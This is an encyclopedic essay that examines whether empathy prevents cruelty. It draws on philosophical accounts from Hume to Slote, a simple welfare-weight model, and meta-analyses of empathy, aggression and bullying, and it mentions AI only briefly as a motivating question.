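# Empathy as a Safeguard Against Cruelty, in People and in Machines

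## What empathy and cruelty are, and why one is thought to prevent the other

Empathy broadly means understanding or sharing what another person feels. The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the English word in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Earlier writers such as David Hume and Adam Smith used "sympathy" with much the same meaning. A common definition of cruelty is willingly causing suffering while enjoying it or not minding it. Many people believe that those who feel with others will not be cruel to them, and that cruel people must lack empathy. Some researchers extend this belief to artificial intelligence and hope that machines with empathy would treat people well. How far the belief holds depends on which of several quite different reactions "empathy" refers to.

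### One injury, several reactions

Suppose a woman shuts a car door on her own fingers and cries out, and a man on the pavement sees it happen.

A baby may start to cry when someone nearby cries. The baby has caught the feeling without knowing whose it is, much as people catch panic in a crowd. Psychologists call this emotional contagion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, it is not empathy proper, which requires some awareness that the feeling started with somebody else.

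The man knows that the pain is hers. He may also know fairly precisely what it feels like, and this knowledge is called cognitive empathy. He can have it without feeling anything, as a doctor could infer what the pain is like from the anatomy of a fingertip.

If he winces and pulls in his own hand, he has affective empathy, which means he feels something like what she feels because she feels it. Researchers disagree about how similar the feelings must be. Martin Hoffman, a developmental psychologist, requires only that the observer's feelings fit the other person's situation better than the observer's own. By that standard, a visitor who feels sad for a seriously ill child can be empathising with her even if she is playing happily, unaware that she is ill.

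The man may also want the woman to be all right, for her sake. This is empathic concern, which many writers call sympathy or compassion, and he can have it without sharing her pain. The Stoic philosopher Seneca thought people were better off not sharing the pain of others. He distrusted pity, which he saw as the condition of people who cannot bear to look at suffering. In *On Clemency*, addressed to the emperor Nero, he describes a wise man who helps the shipwrecked and the poor with a calm face and comforts people who are crying without crying himself.

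That condition is close to what psychologists now call personal distress. The man on the pavement feels sick and shaken, and his feeling is about himself. Daniel Batson, who spent much of his career separating this reaction from concern, identified it by adjectives such as "alarmed", "upset" and "troubled". The man can end his distress by helping the woman or by walking round the corner. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* offers a reading of the parable of the Good Samaritan in which the priest and the Levite who crossed the road may have felt the beaten traveller's suffering so strongly that they fled from it.

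One person can have most of these reactions within a few seconds, so they are hard to measure separately. Nor does one reliably lead to another. Affective empathy sometimes grows into concern, and sometimes overwhelms people and leaves them only distressed. Researchers also define empathy in different ways. A review by Cuff, Brown and colleagues examined 43 definitions. An early one, by the psychologist Ezra Stotland, counted any emotional reaction to another person's perceived emotion, which would include a passer-by's delight at the crushed fingers.

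The man might also have been looking at his phone. He can wince at an injury, but this time he didn't. Keysers and Gazzola, in *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy* (2014), separate what a person can feel from what that person tends to feel unprompted, and they suggest that the tendency may better predict whether someone will make sacrifices to help others. They began with brain imaging of people with psychopathy, a personality pattern of callousness, lack of remorse and antisocial conduct. These people respond weakly when they merely watch someone in pain, but more strongly when an experimenter asks them to empathise. Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, report a similar pattern for unpleasant pictures in general. The psychologist Jamil Zaki goes further and argues that people often have a motive not to empathise.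 So when somebody shows no empathy, an observer cannot tell straight away whether the person lacks the capacity or is not using it.

### What counts as cruelty

"Cruelty" has been less trouble to define than "empathy", but there is one serious dispute about whether it requires enjoyment. Nell (2006), in *Cruelty's rewards*, defines it as the deliberate infliction of pain on other living creatures, "sometimes indifferently, but often with delight". The Oxford English Dictionary also allows both attitudes, as Mayes notes in *Naturalizing Cruelty*. Max Scheler, the German phenomenologist, considered enjoyment central to cruelty, as does Statman (2022), in *Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for Its Own Sake*. Thomas Hobbes, writing in the seventeenth century, instead considered cruelty a form of contempt, "little sense of the calamity of others", and could not conceive of anyone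 enjoying another's great harm with no further end in view.

The older tradition made the same distinction but used different words for it. Seneca confined cruelty to punishment. In his account, the cruel man has a reason to punish but does so without moderation, like the tyrant Phalaris, who supposedly tortured criminals with incredible barbarity but left the innocent alone. Seneca did not call people cruel if they killed strangers for the sake of killing, like the legendary Procrustes. He attributed their acts to "ferocity, which finds pleasure in savagery", or to madness. Thomas Aquinas adopted the distinction in *Question 159. Cruelty* of the *Summa Theologiae*. He derived "cruelty" from *cruditas*, rawness, and understood it as a hardness of heart that makes a person ready to increase a punishment. He considered this a human wickedness, whereas someone who hurts a man merely for the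 pleasure of his torture has sunk to the level of beasts, through bad custom or a corrupt nature. Aquinas called this savagery or brutality. Later usage almost reversed the terms. In the twentieth century, the philosopher Tom Regan called the pleasure-seeking form of cruelty "sadistic" and used "brutal" for the indifferent form.

The word "cruelty" should probably cover both enjoyment of suffering and indifference to it, with the writer saying which is meant. This broad definition still excludes the dentist, who causes pain willingly but neither enjoys it nor is indifferent to it. It includes both the torturer who likes the screaming and the one who hardly notices it. The indifferent torturer lacks concern, while the one who enjoys his work is attracted to suffering. If that attraction is a standing trait, he is predisposed to cruelty in the strict sense and will look for victims. An indifferent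 person who has nothing to gain from hurting anyone may never do so.

Scholars also disagree about how much a cruel agent must understand. Nell restricts cruelty to beings that can attribute suffering to others and intentionally cause it, so a cat playing with a mouse cannot be cruel. Mayes objects that scientists should not define cruelty as uniquely human before investigating whether it is.

### The argument from shared pain

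The strongest form of the case for empathy as a safeguard is a causal chain. When I hurt you, I perceive your pain, and perceiving it makes me feel some of it myself. That feeling is unpleasant, and I can end it by ending your pain, so I stop hurting you.

There are good reasons to think empathy can prevent cruelty. It doesn't require me to be a good person. If your pain causes me discomfort, I have a selfish reason not to hurt you, even if I care only about my own comfort and there is no rule or policeman to stop me. The restraint also grows with the harm, since the worse I hurt you, the worse I feel. It acts while I am still hurting you, whereas punishment comes later, if at all. And if I remember how it felt, I will hesitate before I hurt someone again. When cruelty does happen, this account suggests that the person either failed to perceive the victim's pain or perceived it and felt nothing.

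The discomfort that makes me stop hurting you depends on affective empathy, which means sharing your pain. If I only know that you are in pain, I have no discomfort to escape. Concern would also make me stop, but I would do so because I care about you, whether or not I share your pain.

Researchers often start from some version of the idea that empathy prevents cruelty. The introduction to *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* (2024) states that empathy inhibits aggression and that a lack of it would explain why people with psychopathy harm others. *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking* (2022) calls aversion to other people's distress "a crucial building block of morality".

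### From Hume to Baron-Cohen

Hume tried to explain how a feeling passes from one person to another. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he divided the contents of the mind into impressions, which are felt experiences, and ideas, which are their fainter copies. Usually the impression comes first, but in sympathy the idea does. I take your cry as a sign that you are in pain, and my imagination enlivens that idea until it becomes an impression, a pain of my own. Throughout, I think of the original pain as yours, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the difference between Hume's sympathy and contagion. "The minds of men are mirrors to one another", he wrote. He thought we share joy and anger this way as readily as pain, so he never saw sympathy as just a restraint on cruelty. He also saw that sympathy weakens with distance, and he wanted an impartial point of view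 to correct it. Still, he doubted whether wholly unprovoked and disinterested malice had ever existed in a human heart.

In the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), Jean-Jacques Rousseau treats pity mainly as a restraint. He describes it as a natural repugnance at seeing any feeling creature suffer, above all a fellow human. He thought it came before all reflection and that animals showed signs of it. Among people without laws, pity takes the place of law. It keeps a strong man who can hope to find food elsewhere from taking it from a small child or a frail old man. Rousseau feared that reasoning could weaken pity. He gives the example of a philosopher who hears a murder under his window, covers his ears, argues with himself a little and stays in bed.

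James Blair, a psychologist who studies psychopathy, developed a testable explanation for the repugnance. His early theory proposed a violence inhibition mechanism, which a Metapsychology review of his book *The Psychopath* describes as innate and common to many mammals. *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder* (2024), a review of research on persistently aggressive young people, explains that in this theory the aggressor first registers signs of distress, then withdraws in response. It cites evidence that a sad face can end a child's attack.

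The mechanism also explains how children might learn not to attack. In the laboratory, an animal that repeatedly hears a tone followed by a loud, unpleasant noise comes to fear the tone. Blair, in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, argues that a victim's sadness and fear work like the noise. When a boy hits his sister and she cries, the crying is unpleasant to him, and after enough repetitions the thought of hitting is unpleasant too. He can learn the same lesson by watching another child do the hitting. A smack from a parent teaches it badly, because it comes late and only when the parent is around, while his sister's distress follows every time. The parent is also the best predictor of the smack, so the boy learns to fear the parent. Blair and Morton (1995), in *Putting cognition into sociopathy*, had already written that they saw no evidence that children acquire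 morality through punishment, and better evidence, taken from Hoffman's review, that they acquire it by attending to victims.

In Blair's version, the boy has to find his sister's crying unpleasant, but his feeling doesn't have to resemble hers, so the second link in the chain isn't strictly necessary.

Hoffman gives the fullest account of how this reaction develops. A newborn cries when another newborn cries. A slightly older child who sees a playmate in tears may go to her own mother for comfort, or bring the playmate her own teddy bear. She doesn't grasp that the other child has separate feelings, or start to give help that suits him, until after the middle of her second year. Later, she can feel for people she cannot see and for whole groups. Some of this depends on quick, automatic processes such as mimicry and conditioning, and some requires language or a deliberate effort to imagine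 the other's position. Hoffman knew that people empathise more with those who are near and familiar, and he thought moral agents also need principles of care and justice. But he called empathy the "bedrock of morality" and thought people would have no motive to act on those principles without it.

Simon Baron-Cohen, a Cambridge psychologist, starts with cruel acts and tries to explain them. In *The Science of Evil* (2011) he proposes replacing the word "evil", which he thinks explains nothing, with "empathy erosion". He defines empathy as recognising what another person thinks or feels and responding with an appropriate emotion, so a person who reads others well but responds inappropriately still has a deficit. The erosion may last for a moment of rage or for a lifetime. Philosophy Talk's *The Psychology of Cruelty* presents the popular form of the theory, in which someone whose empathy has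 eroded stops seeing the other person as fully human and then finds it easy to be cruel. The usual evidence is that perpetrators of genocide called their victims vermin or cockroaches. Baron-Cohen has high hopes for empathy as a remedy, calling it a "universal solvent" in which any problem becomes soluble.

These writers are not all defending the same thing. Their arguments support at least three claims, and evidence for one of them may leave the others untouched:

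1. **Empathy excludes cruelty.** Nobody can feel with a victim and be cruel to that victim at the same time. A single clear case of someone doing both would refute this.
2. **Empathy makes cruelty less likely.** This allows for exceptions, even many of them. Testing it takes comparisons between people with more and less empathy or, better, experiments that raise empathy and record how people then behave.
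3. **The absence of empathy explains cruelty.** To establish this it is not enough to find that cruel people lack empathy. The lack has to account for their wanting to hurt someone, or at least for their going ahead when others with the same motive would have stopped.

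## Philosophical arguments on whether empathy excludes cruelty

Max Scheler argued in *Das Mitgefühl* ("fellow-feeling") that every cruel person comes close to being a counterexample to the claim that empathy excludes cruelty. *Das Mitgefühl* is the opening part of a book he published in 1913 and heavily revised in 1923. His argument depends on two German words that English tends not to distinguish clearly.

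*Nachfühlen*, roughly "feeling after", means grasping what another person's feeling is like. It is more than knowing that someone is in pain and less than being in pain oneself. Scheler compares it to seeing a landscape in memory, which is a real kind of seeing although the landscape is gone. Someone can understand a drowning man's terror without feeling even a weak terror himself. *Mitfühlen* means taking part in the feeling, as when we pity a man for his grief, and *Nachfühlen* may never lead to it. Scheler thinks it makes perfect sense to tell someone "I can feel that very well, but I have no pity for you". Novelists and historians need a great deal of *Nachfühlen*, but they can do their work without pitying anybody.

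Scheler argues that cruelty requires the ability to feel another person's pain, because the cruel man's pleasure grows as he feels his victim's pain increase. Cruelty therefore cannot consist in numbness to other people. Scheler finds that numbness in patients with melancholia, who are so absorbed in their own feelings that they cannot feel anyone else's. He also distinguishes cruelty from brutality (*Roheit*), in which a person registers another's suffering but disregards it. Someone who truly mistook a man for a block of wood, and handled him like one, could not be brutal to him, because he would not register any suffering to disregard.

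The popular theory that people become cruel when they stop seeing the victim as human fits the man with the block of wood better than it fits Scheler's cruel man. But Scheler describes what cruelty is like and gives no evidence of how many people who hurt others match his description. *Nachfühlen* is also a rich sort of cognitive empathy, so a defender of the conventional view can accept Scheler's account of it and still insist that *sharing* the pain would have stopped the torturer.

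### Schopenhauer's three incentives

In his 1840 essay *On the Basis of Morals*, Arthur Schopenhauer traced human conduct, including cruelty, to three incentives, which he thought everybody has in different proportions. Egoism is the desire for one's own well-being, compassion the desire for another's, and malice the desire for another's misfortune. Hassan (2025), in *The Poison in the Snake's Fang*, quotes Schopenhauer's maxims for egoism and malice. The egoist's is "Help no one; rather harm everyone if it brings you advantage", and the malicious person's is "Harm everyone to the extent that you can". An egoist might ruin someone's life for a small gain, but would be just as happy with the gain alone. A malicious person wants the ruin itself, and may pursue it against his own interest.

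An egoist and a malicious man can be hard to tell apart by their behavior. Hassan imagines both taking part in a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority tells them to give a stranger in another room increasingly painful electric shocks. Both obey. Afterwards they learn that the stranger was an actor who felt nothing. The egoist doesn't mind, but the malicious man is badly disappointed because he wanted the stranger to suffer.

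Hassan argues that the malicious man is not just an egoist with unusual tastes, even though he gets pleasure from all this. The argument is one that the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler used about kindness. A person who enjoys helping a neighbour must already care how the neighbour fares, or the help would give her no pleasure. Similarly, nobody can enjoy a victim's pain without first having an interest in it.

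Julian Young, another reader of Schopenhauer, has a better objection. Schopenhauer wrote that malicious people are in torment and try to soften their own suffering by looking at other people's. The victim's pain then works like a painkiller, so seeking it is self-interested. Hassan replies that malice can develop. A man may start by lashing out for relief and, through habit, come to want the other's suffering whether or not it relieves him. Schopenhauer says in one late passage that the search for relief "eventually develops into actual malice", but he doesn't explain how, so much of this reply is Hassan's own. If Young is right, anything else that eased the man's misery should end his cruelty, whereas on Hassan's account he could stay cruel even after his misery ended.

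Schopenhauer also noticed a pleasure that is easy to mistake for malice. He quoted Lucretius on the joy of watching from the shore as a ship struggles in a storm, which comes from knowing that one is safe. He thought this joy was very close to true malice. It may be, but the person on the shore does not wish for the storm.

### Whether cruelty requires enjoyment

Daniel Statman reserves "cruelty" for something close to Schopenhauer's malice. On his account, cruelty is a disposition to delight in inflicting suffering itself, the same thing psychologists study as everyday sadism. Cruel people need not understand their victims' moral standing, and the act need not be wrong, so a hangman who relished carrying out a just sentence could count as cruel. Statman also thinks cruelty belongs primarily to agents, and that their actions are not always reliable evidence of it.

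Many philosophers have used the word "cruelty" more widely. In *Grausamkeit*, an anthology that runs from Aristotle to Nietzsche, Schotte (2023) finds agreement since antiquity that cruelty is the excessive and extremely reprehensible infliction of suffering, a definition that does not include pleasure. This wider use is plausible. If a guard left prisoners in a freezing cell overnight because he couldn't be bothered to fetch the key to a warmer one, they would call him cruel, and it would be strange to tell them they were wrong because he didn't enjoy it.

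How cruelty is defined affects what a lack of empathy could explain. It might explain the guard's behavior, since he would probably have fetched the key if the prisoners' shivering had troubled him. It cannot by itself explain Statman's cruel person, who enjoys other people's pain, because a lack of discomfort at that pain is not enough to make someone enjoy it.

### A model with one number

A little arithmetic makes the difference exact. Suppose an agent values an act at its own gain plus *w* times the other person's gain:

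value = own gain + *w* × other's gain

The welfare weight *w* measures how much the other's welfare counts with the agent and in which direction. A positive *w* stands for care, zero for indifference and a negative *w* for cruelty in Statman's sense. The agent acts if the value is above zero. For example, suppose an act reduces the victim's welfare by 10. In one version the agent gains 2 from it, and in the other the agent loses 2.

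| *w* | The act gives the agent 2 | The act costs the agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 − 5 = −3, refuses | −2 − 5 = −7, refuses |
| 0 | 2 + 0 = 2, acts | −2 + 0 = −2, refuses |
| −0.3 | 2 + 3 = 5, acts | −2 + 3 = 1, acts |

The indifferent agent and the cruel one behave alike when there is something to gain, but differently when hurting the victim would leave them worse off. The agent's own share of the value is then −2, so only a negative *w* can raise the total above zero, and in this example it must be below −0.2. The test works only if "own gain" includes everything the agent gets out of the act. For example, a shopkeeper who spends a fortune suing a petty thief may look spiteful but be building a reputation that will deter other thieves.

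An agent that cares only a little may also do the harmful act. With *w* = 0.1 and a gain of 2, the value is 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent goes ahead. Care prevents this harm only when *w* is at least 0.2, and a larger gain would raise that threshold. Researchers who train artificial agents with a positive *w* face the same problem.

In this model, more accurate cognitive empathy makes a caring agent safer and a cruel one more dangerous, but doesn't change what an indifferent agent does. Suppose each agent believes that the harm to the victim will be 3 when it will really be 10. The caring agent, offered a gain of 2, calculates 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and does harm by mistake, though it would refuse if it knew the true figure. The cruel agent, which would lose 2 by acting, calculates −2 + 0.9 = −1.1 and doesn't bother, but would act if it knew. Accuracy also helps a cruel agent choose its methods, as when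 a spiteful brother knows which remark his sister will still be thinking about next week.

People rarely feel the same way about everybody. An agent might love Anna, with a weight of 0.5, and hate Boris, with a weight of −0.3. Suppose an act would leave the agent 2 units worse off, Anna 5 better off and Boris 10 worse off. Its value to the agent is −2 + 2.5 + 3 = 3.5, so the agent does it. If the agent were indifferent to Boris, with a weight of zero, the value would fall to −2 + 2.5 = 0.5, and the agent would still accept a loss and hurt Boris, purely for Anna's sake. Accepting a loss to do something that hurts someone is therefore a sign of malice only if nobody the agent cares about benefits. Removing Anna's gain shows which kind of agent it is. The act is then worth −2 to an agent that is indifferent to Boris, which no longer does it, and 1 to an agent that hates him, which still does.

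The two weights in the first case average 0.1, so this agent might score as slightly kind on a questionnaire about feelings towards people in general, despite its ill will towards Boris.

### Sharing a pain and enjoying it

The cruel agent described so far knows about the victim's pain but does not share it. According to the argument from shared pain, sharing a victim's pain stops people from being cruel, so a person who enjoys the pain cannot be sharing it, however well he understands it.

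Scheler would reply that nobody shares a bodily pain in that sense. Two parents standing over their child's body can feel one grief together, but only one person can have a particular toothache, and others can only respond to it, with pity or with pleasure. Scheler also thinks that if I catch your suffering, I stop pitying you, because I now have my own suffering, which I try to escape by avoiding the sight of yours. Some philosophers find it hard to see how anyone could feel another's emotion without having it. *I Feel You*, a defence of Scheler's view, argues that they are confusing different forms of feeling.

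Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu defend empathy, but their position here is close to Scheler's. In *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* (2017), they point out that when a man hits his thumb with a hammer, someone who empathises with him only imagines feeling pain in her own thumb. Imagined pain is fainter than real pain, so it moves her less. Someone wired to the man's nerves would feel his pain in full and want it to stop about as badly as he did, but she would not be empathising, any more than people empathise with their own headaches. A torturer wired to his victim would probably stop, but the argument from shared pain depends on his actually feeling the victim's pain, which empathy doesn't involve on this account. Because Persson and Savulescu understand empathy as imagining, they accept that even malice can involve it.

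Some people feel real, if weaker, distress at another's pain, but they can still enjoy that pain. Distress and enjoyment can mix, as when people press on bruises or pay to be frightened in cinemas. Suppose the agent with *w* = −0.3 also suffers a tenth of whatever its victim suffers. When the victim loses 10, the agent gains 3 from the loss and suffers 1 in distress, which leaves it 2 better off. The distress would have to reach three tenths of the victim's pain to cancel the gain. Perpetrators can also learn to manage their distress. Hannah Arendt thought Heinrich Himmler had taught his killers to pity themselves for what they had to see.

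The psychiatrist George Ainslie has suggested that empathy can contribute to cruelty. In "Cruelty may be a self-control device against sympathy", a 2006 comment on Victor Nell's article about the rewards of cruelty, he tries to explain the emotional savouring of a victim's suffering, which he calls "negative empathy". He sets aside dispassionate cruelty and the euphoria of hunting or battle. His explanation draws on his theory of temptation, in which people overvalue rewards that are close at hand and so are always at risk of breaking their own resolutions. Feeling with somebody who has given in makes giving in more attractive. A man who has sworn off drink, for instance, may find it dangerous to sympathise with a cheerful drunk. Despising the drunk and enjoying his hangover is an easy way to protect the resolution.

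If Ainslie is right, the man is cruel to the drunk in order to fight off the sympathy he could so easily feel, and without that sympathy he would have no need for the cruelty. This is a conjecture, and it is unlikely to cover every case. It fits a bully who torments a boy for crying better than it fits a guard who picks his victims at random. Psychologists have since measured affective dissonance, a broader tendency to respond to other people's feelings with contrary ones.

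The objection supports the claim that empathy makes cruelty less likely. Distress at a victim's pain counteracts the wish to cause it, and outweighs that wish if the distress is strong enough and the cruel person can't escape it. But empathy excludes cruelty only if the distress outweighs the wish every time.

### Slote's reply

The American philosopher Michael Slote has made larger claims for empathy than almost anyone. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, quotes him calling it the "cement of the moral universe". In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007), Slote holds that an act is wrong when it reflects a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. He can therefore reply that Scheler's cruel man and the torturer who winces have some form of empathy but lack the fully developed empathic concern that excludes cruelty.

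The reply then depends on what "fully developed" means. Slote draws on Martin Hoffman's stages of childhood empathy, which could supply an independent standard. By that standard, the reply is an empirical claim that could be false. It implies that an adult who has reached Hoffman's last stage, and can feel for absent strangers and whole groups, never enjoys hurting anyone. Anna's friend could be a counterexample, because she may have gone through every stage and feel deeply for Anna, Anna's family and refugees she has never met, and still hate Boris.

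Slote could say that her hatred shows her concern isn't fully developed. But if any act of cruelty is enough to show that, no cruel person could be a counterexample, and the conventional view becomes true by definition. Kauppinen makes a similar complaint about Simon Baron-Cohen's definition of empathy, which requires an "appropriate" emotional response. Kauppinen says that people should of course respond appropriately, so the definition makes it trivial to argue that empathy matters. He adds that no science can measure what is appropriate.

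Even if Slote finds a standard that isn't circular, his reply is incomplete. An agent with *w* = 0 and an agent with *w* = −0.3 both lack concern for the victim, so the reply is true of both, but it doesn't explain why the second would accept a loss to do harm. Similarly, saying that a man in debt has no savings is true but leaves out the debt.

Slote can still make a more modest claim, that someone who cares strongly enough about a person for her own sake will not set out to make her suffer for fun. That seems right, and in the model it follows almost from arithmetic alone. But the protection comes from concern, and it covers only the people the caring person is concerned about. Whether the caring person also shares their feelings does not change the model's sum.

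### The case against empathy

The philosopher Jesse Prinz and the psychologist Paul Bloom think empathy has a much smaller part in morality than Slote gives it. Slote thinks moral approval is itself an empathic feeling. Camassa (2019) explains in *"I Don't Want Your Compassion!"* that, in Slote's account, an observer who sees a kind act feels warmth, which is approval, and one who sees a heartless act feels a chill, which is disapproval.

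Prinz (2011), in *Against Empathy*, objects that the feelings we share through empathy are the wrong ones to explain moral approval and blame. A person who receives help feels grateful, while a bystander who approves of the helper feels admiration. The victim of a robbery may feel despair, while the bystander feels angry. The bystander need not have caught this anger from the victim, since people also get angry on behalf of someone who hasn't yet noticed that a thief has picked her pocket. Feeling a chill toward someone also isn't the same as blaming them. We fail to empathize with people whose tastes differ from ours without thinking they have done wrong, and a recovering paedophile may understand another's urges from the inside and still condemn what he does.

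According to Prinz, people can also make moral judgments without thinking about how anyone feels. They condemn tax evasion without picturing a victim because they have learned to react to that kind of act. Camassa accepts this much. Prinz then argues that children could learn these reactions without empathy. A girl who hits someone may get shouted at or sent to her room. She feels frightened or ashamed, worries about losing her parents' love, and copies their outrage the next time she sees someone being hit. She can learn all this without considering how her victim felt. People with psychopathy might fail to learn because they generally feel little fear or sadness, and their lack of empathy would then be one symptom of a broader emotional deficit.

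This contradicts James Blair, who thought people learn morality well from a victim's distress but badly from punishment. Camassa is nearer to Blair. He recalls his parents asking how he would feel if his sister did the same to him, a method Hoffman calls induction. He doubts that a child who is only told that taking the last biscuit is greedy will feel real guilt about it, because she would see the rule as a convention imposed by others. He also notes that Prinz, who wants to explain moral development without empathy, had earlier written that a child who hits someone and sees the hurt feels bad by emotional contagion, which many psychologists count as a simple form of empathy. Still, Camassa admits that nobody has shown empathy to be necessary for moral development. If Prinz is even partly right, fear, guilt and outrage can restrain a person who shares nobody's pain, so a lack of empathy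 is not enough to explain why someone is cruel.

Bloom is more concerned with where empathy leads people who have plenty of it. In "Against Empathy", a 2014 essay in *Boston Review*, he objects to feeling what others feel, not to kindness. He argues that we feel this empathy more readily for attractive people and those who resemble us, and that we feel it for one identifiable person but not for a thousand. Empathy doesn't help us see that losing a hundred strangers is worse than losing one person whose name we have learned. He would rather rely on compassion, which he describes as a more distanced concern. If a close friend's child has drowned, a compassionate person can love her friend and want to help without feeling the same anguish. In his 2016 book, also called *Against Empathy*, Bloom adds that empathy for people close to us is "a powerful force for war and atrocity".

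### Empathy corrected by reflection

Persson and Savulescu argue that Prinz's complaints about empathy are inconsistent. Prinz says that empathy motivates people very little, but also that it leads them to favour one patient over others in greater need, which it couldn't do without motivating them. They add that compassion and concern, which Bloom prefers to empathy, also lead people to favour friends over strangers and one identifiable person over a group, most likely because both grow out of empathy. Outrage, which Prinz would put in empathy's place, is just as easily misdirected, since adults can teach a child to feel it toward people who work on Sundays.

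They are less convincing on war and atrocity. They say that anger at an aggressor comes from an instinct to return harm for harm, that empathy with the victim only amplifies it, and that empathy with the aggressor would calm it. But Bloom's argument mostly holds even if empathy only amplifies anger. Cruelty may not require anger either. In the example where the agent was indifferent to Boris, it had no grudge against him and nothing to avenge, but caring about Anna was enough to make it cruel to him.

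Persson and Savulescu mainly propose correcting empathy by deliberately using the imagination. A person who hears that she will be in severe pain this afternoon pictures it at once and is frightened, but she barely pictures pain that is due next year. She can reason that next year's pain will be just as real when it comes, and so make herself imagine it and act sooner. She can do the same for other people. When the victims are strangers who repel her, she can ask whether being dirty or deformed makes their suffering matter less, decide that it doesn't, and make the effort to imagine it. When there are thousands of victims, she can imagine one and remind herself that each of the others is as real. Persson and Savulescu don't expect this to remove the bias completely, and they grant that people who imagine too much suffering may burn out.

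Kauppinen offers a related answer that goes back to David Hume and Adam Smith. He describes a beggar who politely asks a rich man for a coin, and the rich man brushes him aside. Anyone who takes the beggar's side feels his resentment, but the rich man thinks that he has worked hard and that handouts discourage self-reliance. A bystander who empathises with both has conflicting feelings about the same act. She could escape the conflict by joining the rich man for cocktails and forgetting the beggar, but that wouldn't resolve the quarrel between the two men. Kauppinen thinks she should instead adjust her feelings until anyone else who made the same effort could share them. In practice, this means feeling less for those close to her and more for those who are distant or different. He gives the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as an example of many people doing the opposite, feeling intensely for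 their own side and explaining away the other's suffering.

Kauppinen says that he is explaining moral judgment, not good behaviour, so his answer meets Prinz's criticism without showing that anyone will act better. Persson and Savulescu do make a claim about action, but their method needs some motive to start from. In what they describe as a sort of "motivational bootstrapping", people who already care a little about someone reflect, make themselves imagine more and come to care more. An agent whose weight for a stranger is 0.1 might raise it in this way. An agent whose weight is zero has no concern to build on, though a sense of justice might prompt it to make the effort. An agent that hates Boris can also imagine his pain in detail, and may enjoy doing so.

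## Personality surveys and clinical comparisons

If empathy makes cruelty less likely, more empathic people should hurt others less. Psychologists usually test this by giving people one questionnaire about empathy and another about aggression, then calculating how closely the scores correspond. The result is a correlation, *r*, which lies between −1 and 1. A negative *r* means more empathic people tend to be less aggressive, and an *r* of zero means there is no tendency either way. A meta-analysis pools the correlations from many studies.

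### How much less aggressive empathic people are

Vachon, Lynam and Johnson (2014), in *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression*, pooled 106 results from adults, including students, members of the public and criminals. The overall correlation between empathy and aggression was −.11. It was −.20 for verbal aggression, −.12 for physical aggression and −.09 for sexual aggression. They found the relationship surprisingly weak, given that therapists who treat aggressive offenders often try to increase their empathy.

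With a correlation of −.11, about 1% of the variation in aggression goes along with variation in empathy, a share found by squaring the correlation. In a group of 200 adults split into a less empathic half and a more empathic half, about 50 of the 100 less empathic people would be among the more aggressive half of the whole group if empathy had nothing to do with aggression. With a correlation of −.11, the number is about 54, and with −.20 it is about 56. A correlation of −.5 would bring it to 67.

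Such a small effect could still matter for rare and extreme behaviour. Suppose both traits follow a bell curve with a correlation of −.11. People in the least empathic 1% would then be two or three times as likely as the average person to be among the most aggressive 0.1%, though that is still only two or three people in a thousand. But this calculation assumes that the pattern holds far beyond the people surveyed. A sample of a few hundred students and volunteers is unlikely to include a single torturer, and the correlation mostly reflects insults, threats and fights.

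*The relation between empathy and offending* (van Langen et al., 2014) pooled 38 studies with 6,631 participants and found that offenders scored lower on empathy than non-offenders. For cognitive empathy, the two averages differed by .43 standard deviations (*d* = .43), which means a randomly chosen non-offender would score higher than a randomly chosen offender about 62% of the time. For affective empathy, *d* was .19, and the non-offender would score higher about 55% of the time, not much better than chance.

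This fits poorly with the argument from shared pain, which depends on affective empathy and predicts a larger gap in it. But both figures varied with the participants' age and sex and with the test used, and the affective figure also varied with how many characteristics the researchers had matched between the groups. "Offender" is also a broad category, which can include burglars who made sure nobody was home.

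Ritchie, Neufeld and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting youth aggression with empathy and callous unemotional traits*, found much the same in children and adolescents. Across 192 results, the correlations between empathy and aggression ranged from −.06 to −.26, depending on the kinds of empathy and aggression. Callous-unemotional traits, a pattern of little guilt, little concern for others and shallow emotion, predicted aggression better, with correlations from .30 to .37. In the example of the 200 people, a correlation of .37 would put 62 of the 100 most callous in the more aggressive half. Part of this difference may reflect overlap between the measures, since adults are likely to describe a child as callous because of how the child has treated someone.

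None of these figures shows what causes what. A boy may hit other children because their crying doesn't bother him, but a boy who hits often may also get used to the crying. A violent father could make his son both aggressive and numb, in which case teaching the boy empathy might not stop the hitting. An offender who has spent ten years in prison may have learned there not to care how other people feel.

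### Bullies who understand their victims

Bullying is closer to cruelty than most aggression is, because the bully picks on someone weaker, usually more than once. *A Meta-Analytic Review on the Social–Emotional Intelligence Correlates* (Imuta, Song and colleagues, 2022) combined 128 studies of 187,454 children and adolescents aged 3 to 18. Other children are present at most bullying, so the analysis covered everyone's role, including followers who help or laugh along, defenders who step in and outsiders who stay out of it.

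Bullies and followers had somewhat less affective and cognitive empathy than other children, with correlations between −.11 and −.22, similar to those for aggression in general. Defenders had more empathy, and their correlations across all the abilities measured ranged from .18 to .32. Empathy may therefore do more to make children protect a victim than to stop them from bullying. The defenders' figures need some caution, because an earlier meta-analysis that Imuta and colleagues describe found larger effects when children reported their own defending than when classmates named the defenders.

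Researchers have also disagreed about whether bullies understand other people. Imuta and colleagues found no relation between being a bully and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, intend and feel, so on average bullies seem to be neither better nor worse at it than other children. The old stereotype was of a strong, slow-witted child who doesn't realise what he is doing. In 1999 Jon Sutton and his colleagues had proposed nearly the opposite, that a bully who spreads rumours or gets a classmate excluded needs an unusually good theory of mind.

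Bullies had lower cognitive empathy but normal theory of mind, which is odd because both involve understanding other people. This is probably because the studies mostly measured empathy with questionnaires and theory of mind with tests. A bully who can pass a test may rarely bother to think about what his victim feels, and his questionnaire answers may reflect this habit. This would fit Keysers and Gazzola's distinction between what people can feel and what they tend to feel. Alternatively, the questionnaires may not measure understanding very well.

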